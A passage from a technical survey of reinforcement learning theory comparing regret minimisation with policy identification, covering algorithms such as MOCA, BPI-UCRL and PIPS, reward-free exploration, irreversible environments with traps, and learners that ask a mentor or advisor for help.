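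The example also depends on requiring the exactly optimal policy. A wrong choice in s₂ loses 0.1, but only in one episode out of 100, so it lowers the policy's value by 0.001. If ε is 0.001 or more, neither learner has to study s₂.

For the same reason, a learner that cares only about total reward should not make the trips. It reaches s₂ without giving up reward whenever the good first action leads there, and only then does it need to know the better arm. If it stopped after 1,820 episodes without making any trips, it would have visited s₂ about 18 times and, if it had split those visits equally between the arms, would pick the wrong arm about a third of the time. This would lose about 0.0003 per episode, so the final policy would have to be used roughly 2.7 million times before avoiding that loss made up for the 901 units of regret from the trips. Deliberate exploration makes sense when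 the learner practises in a simulator, where lost reward does not matter, or when many others will use the policy.

In a second example, the difference remains even when any ε-optimal policy is acceptable. The good first action leads to one of S states, with probabilities that halve from each state to the next. The other first actions give no reward, but each leads to one particular state with certainty. In each state, one of S + 1 actions succeeds 90% of the time and the others succeed 10% of the time. As ε shrinks, the learner has to know the right action in rarer states. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that a low-regret learner needs order (S/ε) · log(1/δ) episodes, while the leading term for a learner that explores deliberately is of order S² · log(1/δ). With S = 20, S² is 400, while S/ε is 2,000 at ε = 0.01 and about 21 million at ε = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

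### Gap-visitation complexity

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose a general measure of how many episodes a deliberate explorer needs. When every state has a single best action, it is

C* = Σₕ minimum over policies π of [ max over states s of (1/wₕ(s)) · Σₐ 1/Δₕ(s, a)² ]

Here wₕ(s) is the probability that the exploration policy π is in state s at step h. The gap Δₕ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards, and the inner sum leaves out the best action. Up to constants, that sum is the number of samples needed to identify the best action in a bandit, and dividing by wₕ(s) converts visits to s into episodes. The explorer picks the policy that minimizes the number of episodes required for the state that needs the most.

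In the two-step example, taking the bad first action about half the time puts the learner in s₁ and s₂ equally often. The second step then contributes 100/0.5 = 200. The first step contributes only 1, because the two first actions differ in value by 1. If the learner always took the good first action, it would reach s₂ with probability 0.01, and the second step would contribute 100/0.01 = 10,000.

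A learner that needs only an ε-optimal policy can spend fewer episodes on states that are hard to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above W, a loss of ε/W there lowers the value of an episode by at most ε. Measuring an action to within ε/W takes about W²/ε² visits, or W/ε² episodes. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 episodes for a state that the learner can always reach and 10 for a state that it can reach once in 1,000 episodes, again up to constants. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that a state with a tiny gap matters only in proportion to how often some policy visits it.

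The full measure for a given ε also has a term for the number of nearly optimal actions, since the learner must check each one closely. The measure never exceeds H³SA/ε², which is consistent with the worst-case rate. For exact identification, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some environments no learner can do better than C* · log(1/δ), apart from factors of H.

### How MOCA explores

The MOCA algorithm works backwards from the last step. At that step, each state is a separate bandit problem, so the algorithm samples the actions and discards those that are clearly worse. At the step before, it tries an action, follows the choices it has already made for the last step, and records the total reward. This total is a fair sample of what the action is worth given those later choices, so the state is again a bandit problem. The algorithm repeats this until it reaches the first step.

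To collect the samples, MOCA needs a way to reach each state. During this step, it replaces the real rewards with an artificial reward of 1 for every state-action pair that still needs visits and 0 for every other pair. It then runs EULER, an existing low-regret algorithm, on the artificial rewards. EULER explores well here because earning these rewards requires visiting the pairs that still need samples. Once a pair has had enough visits, its artificial reward drops to 0 and EULER restarts.

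MOCA also groups states by how hard they are to reach, because one policy can often visit several of them. Learning to reach these states takes a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for learning which actions are best, so it accounts for little of the total when ε is small.

The constants are again large. With the sample sizes in its published version, MOCA would use more than a million episodes on the two-step example, while a learner that waits would use 91,000. MOCA would have an advantage on this example only if p were below about 1 in 1,000.

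MOCA can also explore states that do not matter. If p were 0, the best policy would never visit s₂. The learner would only have to confirm that the bad first action is bad, but MOCA would still identify the better arm in s₂. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting states by how often nearly optimal policies visit them.

### Regret bounds that do not convert

Low-regret algorithms also have instance-dependent regret bounds of B · log K over K episodes, where B depends on the gaps. Online-to-batch conversion suggests that such a learner could stop once its regret per episode is below εδ, which takes roughly B/(εδ) episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This number grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which looks like a large improvement.

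Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) show in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* that this reasoning fails because B depends on the unknown environment, so the learner cannot calculate when to stop. In the extreme case of an MDP where all actions give the same reward, every policy is optimal and regret is zero from the first episode. The learner must still check that no action is better by enough to matter before it can guarantee that its policy is near-optimal.

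Their proof uses an MDP with many optimal actions. A certain low-regret learner brings its average regret below εδ after a number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of SA. Any PAC learner needs at least

SA · log(1/(4δ)) / (16ε²)

episodes in the same environment. At ε = δ = 0.1, this exceeds their bound for the low-regret learner only when there are more than about 250,000 combinations of state and action, but beyond that the ratio grows almost in proportion to SA.

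In the two-step example, the low-regret learner lacks data about a state that matters for the final policy. Here, it may already be playing an excellent policy but be unable to prove it. The result also shows that the term for nearly optimal actions in MOCA's guarantee is necessary in the worst case, which Wagenmaker and colleagues had left as an open question.

An optimistic learner can still be a PAC learner if it has a proper stopping rule. BPI-UCRL, which Tirinzoni and colleagues analyse, keeps upper and lower limits on the best achievable value and stops when they are within ε of each other. For each state and action, their bound on the number of episodes divides by the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches that pair. In the two-step example this probability is p, so the bound includes the same factor of 1/p. Tirinzoni and colleagues conjecture that optimistic methods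 cannot avoid this factor in the worst case.

If transitions are deterministic, the smallest positive probability is 1. BPI-UCRL is then within a factor of order H³ of the best possible, provided that the transitions are known to be deterministic. BPI-UCRL also does well when p = 0, where MOCA wastes effort. Every policy that visits s₂ then loses 1 in reward on the way, and BPI-UCRL's bound uses this gap of 1 instead of the gap of 0.1 between the arms in s₂. Neither algorithm's guarantee is better in every environment.

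### Contextual bandits

The conflict can arise even without a state that is hard to reach. In each round of a contextual bandit, a situation, called the context, arrives at random, the learner chooses an action, and the round ends. For example, a website might pick an advertisement for each visitor. The learner's actions do not affect which contexts arrive.

Li, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-optimal PAC Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, construct an example with m equally likely contexts and two actions. The learner must choose among m policies, where policy i takes action 1 in context i and action 0 in all others. In the true environment, the action that policy 1 takes in each context has mean reward Δ and the other action has mean reward 0. Both rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

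To be sure that policy 1 is better than policy i, the learner has to try action 1 in context i. If that action paid more than 2Δ there, policy i would be the best. Ruling this out takes about log(1/δ)/(2Δ²) tries, each of which loses Δ. There are m − 1 such contexts, so identification requires a regret of at least about

m · log(1/δ) / (2Δ)

A learner with the best worst-case regret has regret of at most order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore needs at least about m²/Δ² rounds to accumulate the regret that identification requires, while a learner that tries both actions equally often needs only about m/Δ² rounds. With m = 1,000, Δ = 1 and δ = 10%, Li and colleagues' formulas give about 145,000 rounds for the low-regret learner and 6,900 for their own algorithm, constants aside. No algorithm can achieve both the best worst-case regret and the smallest possible number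 of samples in each environment.

The worst-case guarantee causes the conflict here. It allows regret of √T, which grows much faster than log T, but even that is too little to finish the identification quickly.

### Uniform-PAC

In 2017, Christoph Dann, Tor Lattimore and Emma Brunskill introduced Uniform-PAC, a guarantee that covers both aims in the worst case. An ordinary PAC guarantee holds for one chosen ε, so a learner that satisfies it may keep losing almost ε in every later episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, a Uniform-PAC learner plays a policy worse than ε-optimal in fewer than a stated number of episodes, for every ε at once.

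If the limit is C/ε², the regret over K episodes is at most 2√(CK). When the episodes are sorted from largest loss to smallest, the j-th loss can be at most √(C/j), since otherwise too many episodes would have losses above that level. Adding up these bounds over the K episodes gives at most 2√(CK).

The reverse does not hold. A learner that plays a terrible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy otherwise, has regret of order √K but never stops making large mistakes. Uniform-PAC rules this out because it allows only finitely many mistakes of any given size.

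A Uniform-PAC learner can also return a good policy. If at most C/ε² of its episodes use a policy worse than ε-optimal, then a policy drawn uniformly at random from its first C/(ε²δ) episodes is worse than ε-optimal with probability at most δ, plus the probability that the guarantee fails. But such a learner has low regret, so the lower bounds for the two-step example and the contextual bandit apply to it. It can be close to the best worst-case rates for both regret and identification without identifying a good policy quickly in a particular environment.

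### Preparing for any reward function

In reward-free exploration, the learner first collects data without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function and must return an ε-optimal policy for it without further episodes. This guarantee must hold for all reward functions simultaneously.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) showed that exploring enough to prepare for every goal takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring factors of H and logarithms. With a known reward function, SA/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every goal can take S times as many.

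The extra factor arises because the learner must know more about each action. If the reward function is known, it needs only the average value of the next state, but to prepare for every possible reward function, it needs the whole distribution of next states.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, which form 50 equally likely pairs. Within each pair, one state comes up 55% of the time and the other 45%. A known reward function is 1 either in all the likelier states or in all the less likely ones, and the learner wants to know which. It can count how often the action earns a reward, which gives a 5% error rate after about 270 tries. If the reward function can be 1 in any combination of states, the learner must find the likelier state in each pair separately. That takes about 270 tries per pair, or 13,500 in total.

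Later methods need on the order of (H³SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S) episodes. Because S is added to log(1/δ) instead of multiplying it, the penalty shrinks when the allowed failure probability δ is very small. With 20 states and δ = 1%, this is about five times the rate for a known reward function. In linear MDPs, where known features of states and actions determine the rewards and transitions, Wagenmaker and co-authors showed in 2022 that the worst-case penalty disappears, apart from factors of H.

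A reward-free learner has no reason to avoid states that turn out to be bad, so its regret under the reward function announced later can be proportional to the number of episodes. MOCA uses similar techniques to navigate, but it has access to the relevant rewards, so it only has to learn how to reach the states and can then measure the actions directly.

### Towards the best possible identification

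For several years, researchers could compare algorithms such as MOCA only with one another, because nobody had a general instance-dependent lower bound. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first one that covers any finite episodic MDP and any ε, in the limit of small δ. For exact identification with Gaussian rewards, they also have a version for every δ:

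episodes ≥ 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) · min over ρ of [ max over π of Σ (v_π − v*)² / (ρ · Δ(π)²) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of step, state and action. The probability of visiting a given combination is v_π under a worse policy π, v* under the best policy and ρ under the exploration policy. Δ(π) is the difference in value between π and the best policy. The bound requires all optimal policies to have the same visit probabilities.

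In the two-step example, one policy errs only in s₂. Its visits differ from the best policy's with probability p, and its value is lower by pΔ₂, so p cancels in the ratio of these two differences, squared. When the learner must find the exact best policy, identifying the best action is therefore as hard in a rare state as in a common one, but a learner that explores deliberately can do it without waiting for the rare event.

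An algorithm called PEDEL comes within a factor of 8H⁵ of this bound when the best policy is clearly better than the others or when ε is not small. That factor is 25,000 for five steps. PEDEL also has to list every deterministic policy, and the small MDP at the start of this section has 10³⁰ of them. Al-Marjani and colleagues therefore asked whether any algorithm with a practical computing time could nearly match the bound. Their own practical method, PRINCIPLE, needs more episodes than PEDEL.

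*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for exact identification that is optimal as δ approaches zero. Kone and Jamieson write the lower bound as a game like the one behind the characteristic time, except that the learner chooses an exploration policy instead of shares of pulls. Let Γ be the evidence per episode that the best exploration policy yields against the rival MDP that is hardest to rule out. Every learner then needs at least log(1/(2.4δ))/Γ episodes. In the two-step example, Γ is about 0.0025, which the learner achieves by taking the bad first action half the time. If it always takes the good one, the evidence falls to 0.00005 per episode.

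The PIPS algorithm extends top-two Thompson sampling to MDPs. After each episode, it finds the best policy for its current estimate of the MDP. It then samples MDPs that are plausible given the data until it finds one where this policy is not optimal. An online-learning routine uses that MDP to choose where to explore next. The computation per episode grows only as S²AH, and in experiments PIPS used fewer episodes and less computing time than earlier methods.

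The proof assumes a single optimal policy and covers exact identification with a very small δ. Kone and Jamieson propose a simple modification for ε above zero, but the optimality result does not cover it. PIPS therefore resolves the question about computing time in one important case, but the question remains open for finding an approximately optimal policy.

Work on regret has also begun to separate deciding whether to explore from choosing how. Thompson sampling (posterior sampling) for MDPs may explore with a policy that gives little information. In *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) sample a plausible MDP only to test whether its best policy differs from the current one. If it does, the learner explores with a reference policy fixed in advance. They prove that the regret from exploring is logarithmic.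 The constant depends on the reference policy, so the result is a step towards the lower bound for regret but does not yet reach it.

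## Environments where a mistake cannot be undone

In every case so far, exploration gives up some reward but leaves the learner free to act differently afterwards. A bandit learner can choose another arm in the next round, a seller can withdraw a bad price, and the episodic learner in the previous section returns to its starting state. A poor treatment may permanently harm one patient, but the next patient in the trial can still receive the better one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful.

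### One trial, with and without a way back

Suppose a learner has 1,000 rounds and two options. The safe option pays 0.5 in every round. The other option is untried. With probability 0.1 it pays 1 in every round, and otherwise it pays 0 in every round. Always choosing the safe option earns 500.

If the learner can switch back, it should try the new option once. It then earns 1,000 with probability 0.1 and 499.5 otherwise, for an average of about 550. If the choice is final, trying the new option earns 1,000 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 100.

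In intermediate cases, the learner needs some time to get back to the safe option and earns nothing until it does. If a bad outcome uses up d rounds in total, trying the new option is worthwhile when its probability of being good is above d/(1000 + d).

| Rounds lost if the new option is bad | Expected reward from trying it | Probability of being good that justifies a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 0.1% |
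| 10 | 546 | 1% |
| 100 | 505 | 9% |
| 300 | 415 | 23% |
| 1,000 (no way back) | 100 | 50% |

In every row, a single trial identifies the environment with certainty. In the last row, the learner can no longer use what it learned, although others might. If several learners each faced the same new option, the one that tried it would give up 400 in expected reward, and each of the others would gain 50 on average. The trial would raise their combined expected reward if there were more than eight others.

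### Heaven and hell

The learner above knew the probability that the new option was good. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gives an example of what can happen without such knowledge, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* repeats it. The learner's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell, and in the other, the outcomes are swapped.

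A learner that knew its environment would earn n over n rounds, but one that does not know it has to choose before it has any data. If it picks action 1 with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)n in the first environment and pn in the second. These regrets add up to n, so every learner has a regret of at least n/2 in one of the two environments.

The earlier lower bounds arose because the learner had too little evidence, and a longer run could supply more. Here the first reward reveals the environment completely, but regret still grows in proportion to n.

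Waiting does not help either. In the irreversible version of the two-option example, a learner that plays safe for t rounds and then switches has regret 0.5t if the new option is good and 0.5(1000 − t) if it is bad. The two regrets add to 500 for any t, so the regret is at least 250 in one of the two environments.

### Resets, recoverability and diameter

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if entering it forces regret to grow linearly. Most theory assumes that there are no traps or that the environment resets. Some work instead scores each episode against the best the learner could still do given its earlier actions, so entering a trap counts against only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to do well on this score in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not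 in surgery or spacecraft control.

Recoverability is a weaker condition than a reset. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines it in terms of value, meaning discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a learner follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the learner's expected value after the switch approaches what it would have been had the learner followed the best policy from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that in recoverable environments, under mild conditions on the discounting, a version of Thompson sampling has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, but they give no rate.

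The recoverability condition is harder to meet when the learner looks less far ahead. Suppose the learner can always escape a bad state, but needs ten steps without reward to do so. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, those ten steps account for 65% of the remaining value however late the mistake happens, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues also consider a discount schedule under which later mistakes matter less, because the learner's horizon grows roughly as the square root of the step number. The same ten steps then account for 4.9% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million.

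For MDPs that never reset, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of getting back by the diameter, D. This is the average time needed to travel between two states by the fastest policy, for the pair of states where that time is longest. A trap makes the diameter infinite. With S states, A actions and T steps, they prove that every learner has a regret of at least order

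√(DSAT)

in some environment. Their optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, has a regret of at most order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithms. Later algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner sketch the proof in an earlier conference paper with the same title. The hard environment consists of linked copies of a two-state problem. The reward is 0 in the lower state and 1 in the upper state. Each step in the upper state has probability δ of returning to the lower state. In the lower state, every action moves to the upper state with probability δ, except for one good action in one of the copies, which has probability δ + ε. Finding the good action takes on the order of δ/ε² attempts at each action.

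For example, let ε be a tenth of δ, so missing the good action loses 0.024 per step in that copy. Each copy has diameter 1/δ. At a diameter of 10, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 attempts at each action, and at 100 it needs about 10,000. A larger diameter makes exploration slower because most attempts leave the learner where it was.

The regret bound applies when the number of steps T is at least DSA, where D is the diameter, S the number of states and A the number of actions. At T = DSA, the bound equals T up to a constant factor. With 10 states and 10 actions, this happens in a run of a million steps if the diameter is 10,000. Regret is then proportional to the length of the run, as in heaven and hell, even though the learner can get back from every state.

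*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a regret bound that depends on the diameter of only the communicating part of an MDP, where the learner can get from any state to any other. The bound helps when the model includes states that the learner can never reach. It cannot protect against traps that the learner can enter, because the heaven-and-hell argument applies to every algorithm.

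### Why learners that become optimal everywhere are in danger

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners that have none of these assurances and must cope with every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including those with traps. Low regret is impossible in so broad a class, so they use a weaker standard called asymptotic optimality, which requires the learner's value to approach the best value available from its current position. A learner stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

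For any event, a learner guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that the learner eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least some fixed probability within a fixed number of steps. The proof relies on one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's value must not approach 1, as it would if the learner received almost the maximum reward for ever.

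The event they have in mind is the learner's own destruction. They call the learner incapacitated if it loses access to that event, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its power if it cannot even destroy itself.

The proof again compares two environments. Suppose that in the first, the learner carries out some plan nine times and then never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. The second environment is identical until the learner carries out the plan a tenth time, after which every reward is 1. The learner never sees a difference between the two, so it also stops after nine times in the second, where one more attempt would give it the maximum value forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

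The learner must therefore repeat every such plan without end, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt at a plan carries a 1% risk of destruction, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

A slightly weaker form of this result holds for learners that become optimal only on average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem is stronger than the heaven-and-hell result in one respect, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret and still leads to destruction or incapacitation.

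But the result does not show how soon this happens, since the dangerous attempts can be arbitrarily far apart. It also depends on the learner not ruling out any computable environment, however contrived. A learner with good reason to believe that a plan will not suddenly start to yield reward on the tenth attempt could safely give it up. Losing the ability to destroy itself is also not always harmful to a learner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program cannot destroy itself and that nobody would call it incapacitated.

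### The Bayes-optimal learner that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal learner starts with a prior probability for each environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. It can stop exploring, and it is not asymptotically optimal in every environment. Cohen and colleagues give an example where action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior probability that its reward stays at 0 forever. Each step's reward counts 10% less than the previous step's.

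At the first step, trying action 1 once raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875, so the learner should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another trial then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the learner takes action 0 from then on. If action 1 starts to give rewards at step 200, the learner never finds out and earns half of what it could. The optimal seller who stops testing prices gives up revenue for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable, given what happens to learners that never stop exploring.

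How cautious a Bayes-optimal learner is depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make such a learner follow almost any policy. They choose a computable policy and give high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the learner follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They spread the remaining probability over all computable environments.

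While the learner follows π, the punishing environment produces the same data as an ordinary one. The KL divergence between them is zero, as it was between demand curves at an uninformative price, so the data never lower the probability the learner assigns to punishment. If that probability is 99%, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01, and the learner keeps following π as long as π has a higher expected value.

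A much weaker belief in the punishment can also be enough to keep a learner on π. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits and π gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. A learner that believes in the punishment with a probability above 75% expects an average reward of less than 1/4 from deviating, so it prefers π to anything else, even though random guessing would in fact earn 1/2.

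Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but say that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also list exceptions. In MDPs where the learner visits every state whatever it does, a Bayes-optimal learner becomes optimal if its horizon grows without limit. A learner that maximizes only the next reward is unaffected by possible penalties in the distant future, so it succeeds at predicting sequences.

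In an environment with real traps, the dogmatic learner's belief that an action is dangerous could be correct. The learner cannot settle the question from its own data, because the only action that would test the belief might be fatal. It needs information from another source.

### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Because its prior has finite entropy, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

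In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. This guarantee requires that the prior give some probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the learner's horizon stay bounded. The mentor does not have to be close to optimal. Cohen and colleagues do not prove a regret bound or a rate of convergence.

The guarantee also compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee already in a trap would satisfy it. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it is safe overall.

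Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learners had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test mainly shows how valuable that knowledge is.

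### Delegating uncertain actions

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning does have a regret bound, but under stronger assumptions. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite-state MDP and an advisor's policy. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run value. In every state, it must also take an optimal action with probability above some fixed ε.

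The learner samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a short interval. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, the learner delegates the choice to the advisor and observes what happens.

In heaven and hell, one delegation solves the problem. The advisor takes only action 1 under one hypothesis and only action 0 under the other. Neither action passes the check, so the learner delegates. The advisor's action leads to heaven and rules out the wrong hypothesis before the learner makes an irreversible choice of its own.

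Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Kosoy proves that regret is at most of order H^(3/4) and that the number of delegations is about H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the regret bound is 1,000 with 10 delegations at H = 10,000, and one million with 100 delegations at H = 100 million.

The constants are large because the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is below the largest possible regret only when H exceeds about 30 million, even if we set the bound's unspecified constant to 1.

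Always delegating to the advisor would avoid traps but could still lead to high regret. In an ordinary bandit, for instance, an advisor that picks arms at random meets Kosoy's conditions, since no arm is a trap. The learner therefore has to avoid irreversible mistakes and also do better than its advisor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces the finite list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between states. It starts from a default algorithm that performs well when there is no risk of catastrophe. In each round, the learner computes the action this algorithm would take. It takes that action if the current state is close enough to an earlier one where the mentor did the same. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

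This assumes that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. The set of policies the mentor might follow must also be simple enough to learn, as measured by its VC dimension or, when states can arise in less predictable ways, by the stricter Littlestone dimension. Under these assumptions, both the number of requests to the mentor and the regret relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of rounds T.

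The algorithm treats two states as similar if they are within T^(−1/(n+1)) of each other, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Each time the mentor confirms a proposed action, nearby states become familiar for that action. In a state space of unit size, the algorithm can need on the order of T^(n/(n+1)) confirmations per action. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 confirmations with one dimension, 32,000 with three and 250,000 with nine. When states have many dimensions, the algorithm may therefore depend on its mentor for a long time.

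## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven problems, from fixed-length trials to environments with irreversible mistakes.

| Problem | Informative action | What it costs | Growth of regret | What identification needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | Pulling the worse arms | The gap, for each pull | log n at best | A constant share of pulls for every arm, if the error is to fall exponentially |
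| Stopping once the answer is clear | Pulling the best arm and its challengers | The gap for a challenger, only time for the best arm | log(1/δ) | About log(1/δ) samples, and more if regret must be minimal |
| Trials that end in deployment | Giving people the option that looks worse | Their lost benefit, plus the price of running the trial | log of the population | An error rate near 1/n, and far more data to measure every effect |
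| Structured bandits | Sometimes an action known to be bad | A large loss, but only a few times | log n, with a constant that optimism can miss by any factor | Evidence against every rival environment, often from the bad action |
| Pricing and control | Prices or inputs away from the best one | A loss proportional to the information | √T, or about log T if the best action is informative | About 1/ε well-chosen tests for a loss of ε |
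| Episodic reinforcement learning | The action that leads to a rarely visited state | The reward lost on the way there | √K in the worst case, log K in a fixed environment | Enough visits to every state that matters |
| Irreversible environments | An untried action, or an advisor's choice | Possibly all later reward | Proportional to n without help | Sometimes a single step |

### Five sources of conflict

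In the first three problems, the conflict arises because a low-regret learner takes too few samples of the worse options. Correcting this adds fairly little regret. With two Gaussian arms, for example, giving the worse arm a tenth of the pulls raises regret only 11% above the minimum.

In structured bandits, the difficulty is an informative action that earns little reward. Minimizing regret and identifying the environment mostly align here, but optimism and Thompson sampling play that action too rarely.

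In pricing and control, the best action may give no information. In reinforcement learning, a learner that behaves well may rarely reach a state it has to study. In irreversible environments, the learner can get plenty of evidence but too late to use it.

These problems differ widely in regret per unit of evidence. It is 10 in the two-arm example and 8 for the probe. For the seller whose demand curves cross at the best price, it is 25 if a slope difference of 0.1 matters and 2,500 if a difference of 0.01 matters. In the two-step reinforcement learning example, deliberate trips to the rare state add about 200 units of regret per unit of evidence, while waiting adds none but takes about 20,000 episodes. In heaven and hell, the first action identifies the environment but may forfeit all later reward.

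The regret incurred per unit of information explains most of the growth rates in the table. When this ratio is fixed, total regret grows logarithmically. For the seller, the ratio rises without limit as the differences get smaller, and total regret grows as √T. If one observation can forfeit all future reward, total regret grows in proportion to n.

### Where the two goals agree

Hanneke and Yang (2023) proved that a class of bandit problems allows a learner to identify a nearly best arm in a bounded number of rounds exactly when it allows regret per round to fall to zero. Hanneke and Wang (2024) restate this general result in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*.

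A learner with low regret can also recommend a good arm, by a familiar conversion. Conversely, a learner that can identify good arms can achieve low regret by finding an arm within some α of the best, playing it until the reward lost in the search is small compared with the length of the run, and then repeating the process with a smaller α. The two goals therefore conflict only in how fast a learner can reach them and how much reward it loses along the way, not in whether it can reach them. This depends on being able to switch arms freely, which is impossible in heaven and hell.

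Hanneke and Wang also determine which classes of environments are learnable when rewards can have any kind of noise around their averages. Suppose someone has to pick an arm without seeing any data, but can set the probability of picking each one. Let γ be the highest probability they can guarantee, across every environment in the class, of picking an arm whose average reward is within α of the best arm's. The class is learnable exactly when γ is above zero for every α above zero. With K unrelated arms, γ is 1/K. If only one of infinitely many arms gives a reward, and it could be any of them, γ is zero.

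The proof that γ must be positive replaces the real rewards with fair coin flips. Suppose an algorithm finds a good arm in T rounds from rewards of 0 or 1. With probability 2⁻ᵀ, the flips match the rewards the true environment would have given, so the algorithm still returns a good arm about that often without any data. T must therefore be at least about log₂(1/γ). There is also an upper limit, because a learner can draw about 1/γ arms at random and compare them. If γ is one in a million, the lower limit is about 20 rounds and the upper limit is on the order of a million, and there are classes at both ends of this range.

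*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) extends the result to an opponent who can change the average rewards in every round. Regret per round can then fall to zero exactly when γ stays positive after adding all mixtures of the environments to the class. For example, suppose one of the first two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and one arm in an unlimited list of further arms gives 0.9. In a fixed environment, the learner only has to compare the first two arms. If those two arms keep swapping rewards unpredictably, each averages 0.5, and the learner would have to search the unlimited list for the arm that gives 0.9.

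### The decision-estimation coefficient

To measure how hard a problem is for each goal, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, refine a quantity that Foster and other co-authors introduced in 2021. It applies to bandits, pricing and episodic reinforcement learning, where a "decision" is an arm, a price or a whole policy. The learner knows a class of possible environments, or models. The coefficient (DEC) is the most it could lose in a model that its data barely distinguish from a reference model M₀:

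regret DEC(ε) = min over p of [ max over M of E_p[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ], subject to E_p[ D²(M(π), M₀(π)) ] ≤ ε² ]

PAC DEC(ε) = min over p and q of [ max over M of E_p[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ], subject to E_q[ D²(M(π), M₀(π)) ] ≤ ε² ]

Here π is a decision, f_M(π) is its average reward in model M, and π_M is the best decision in that model, so the difference is the loss from choosing π. The letters p and q stand for probability distributions over decisions, and E_p and E_q for averages over them. M(π) is the distribution of what the learner observes after decision π. The squared Hellinger distance D² measures how different two such distributions are. For two coins with success rates a and b, it is

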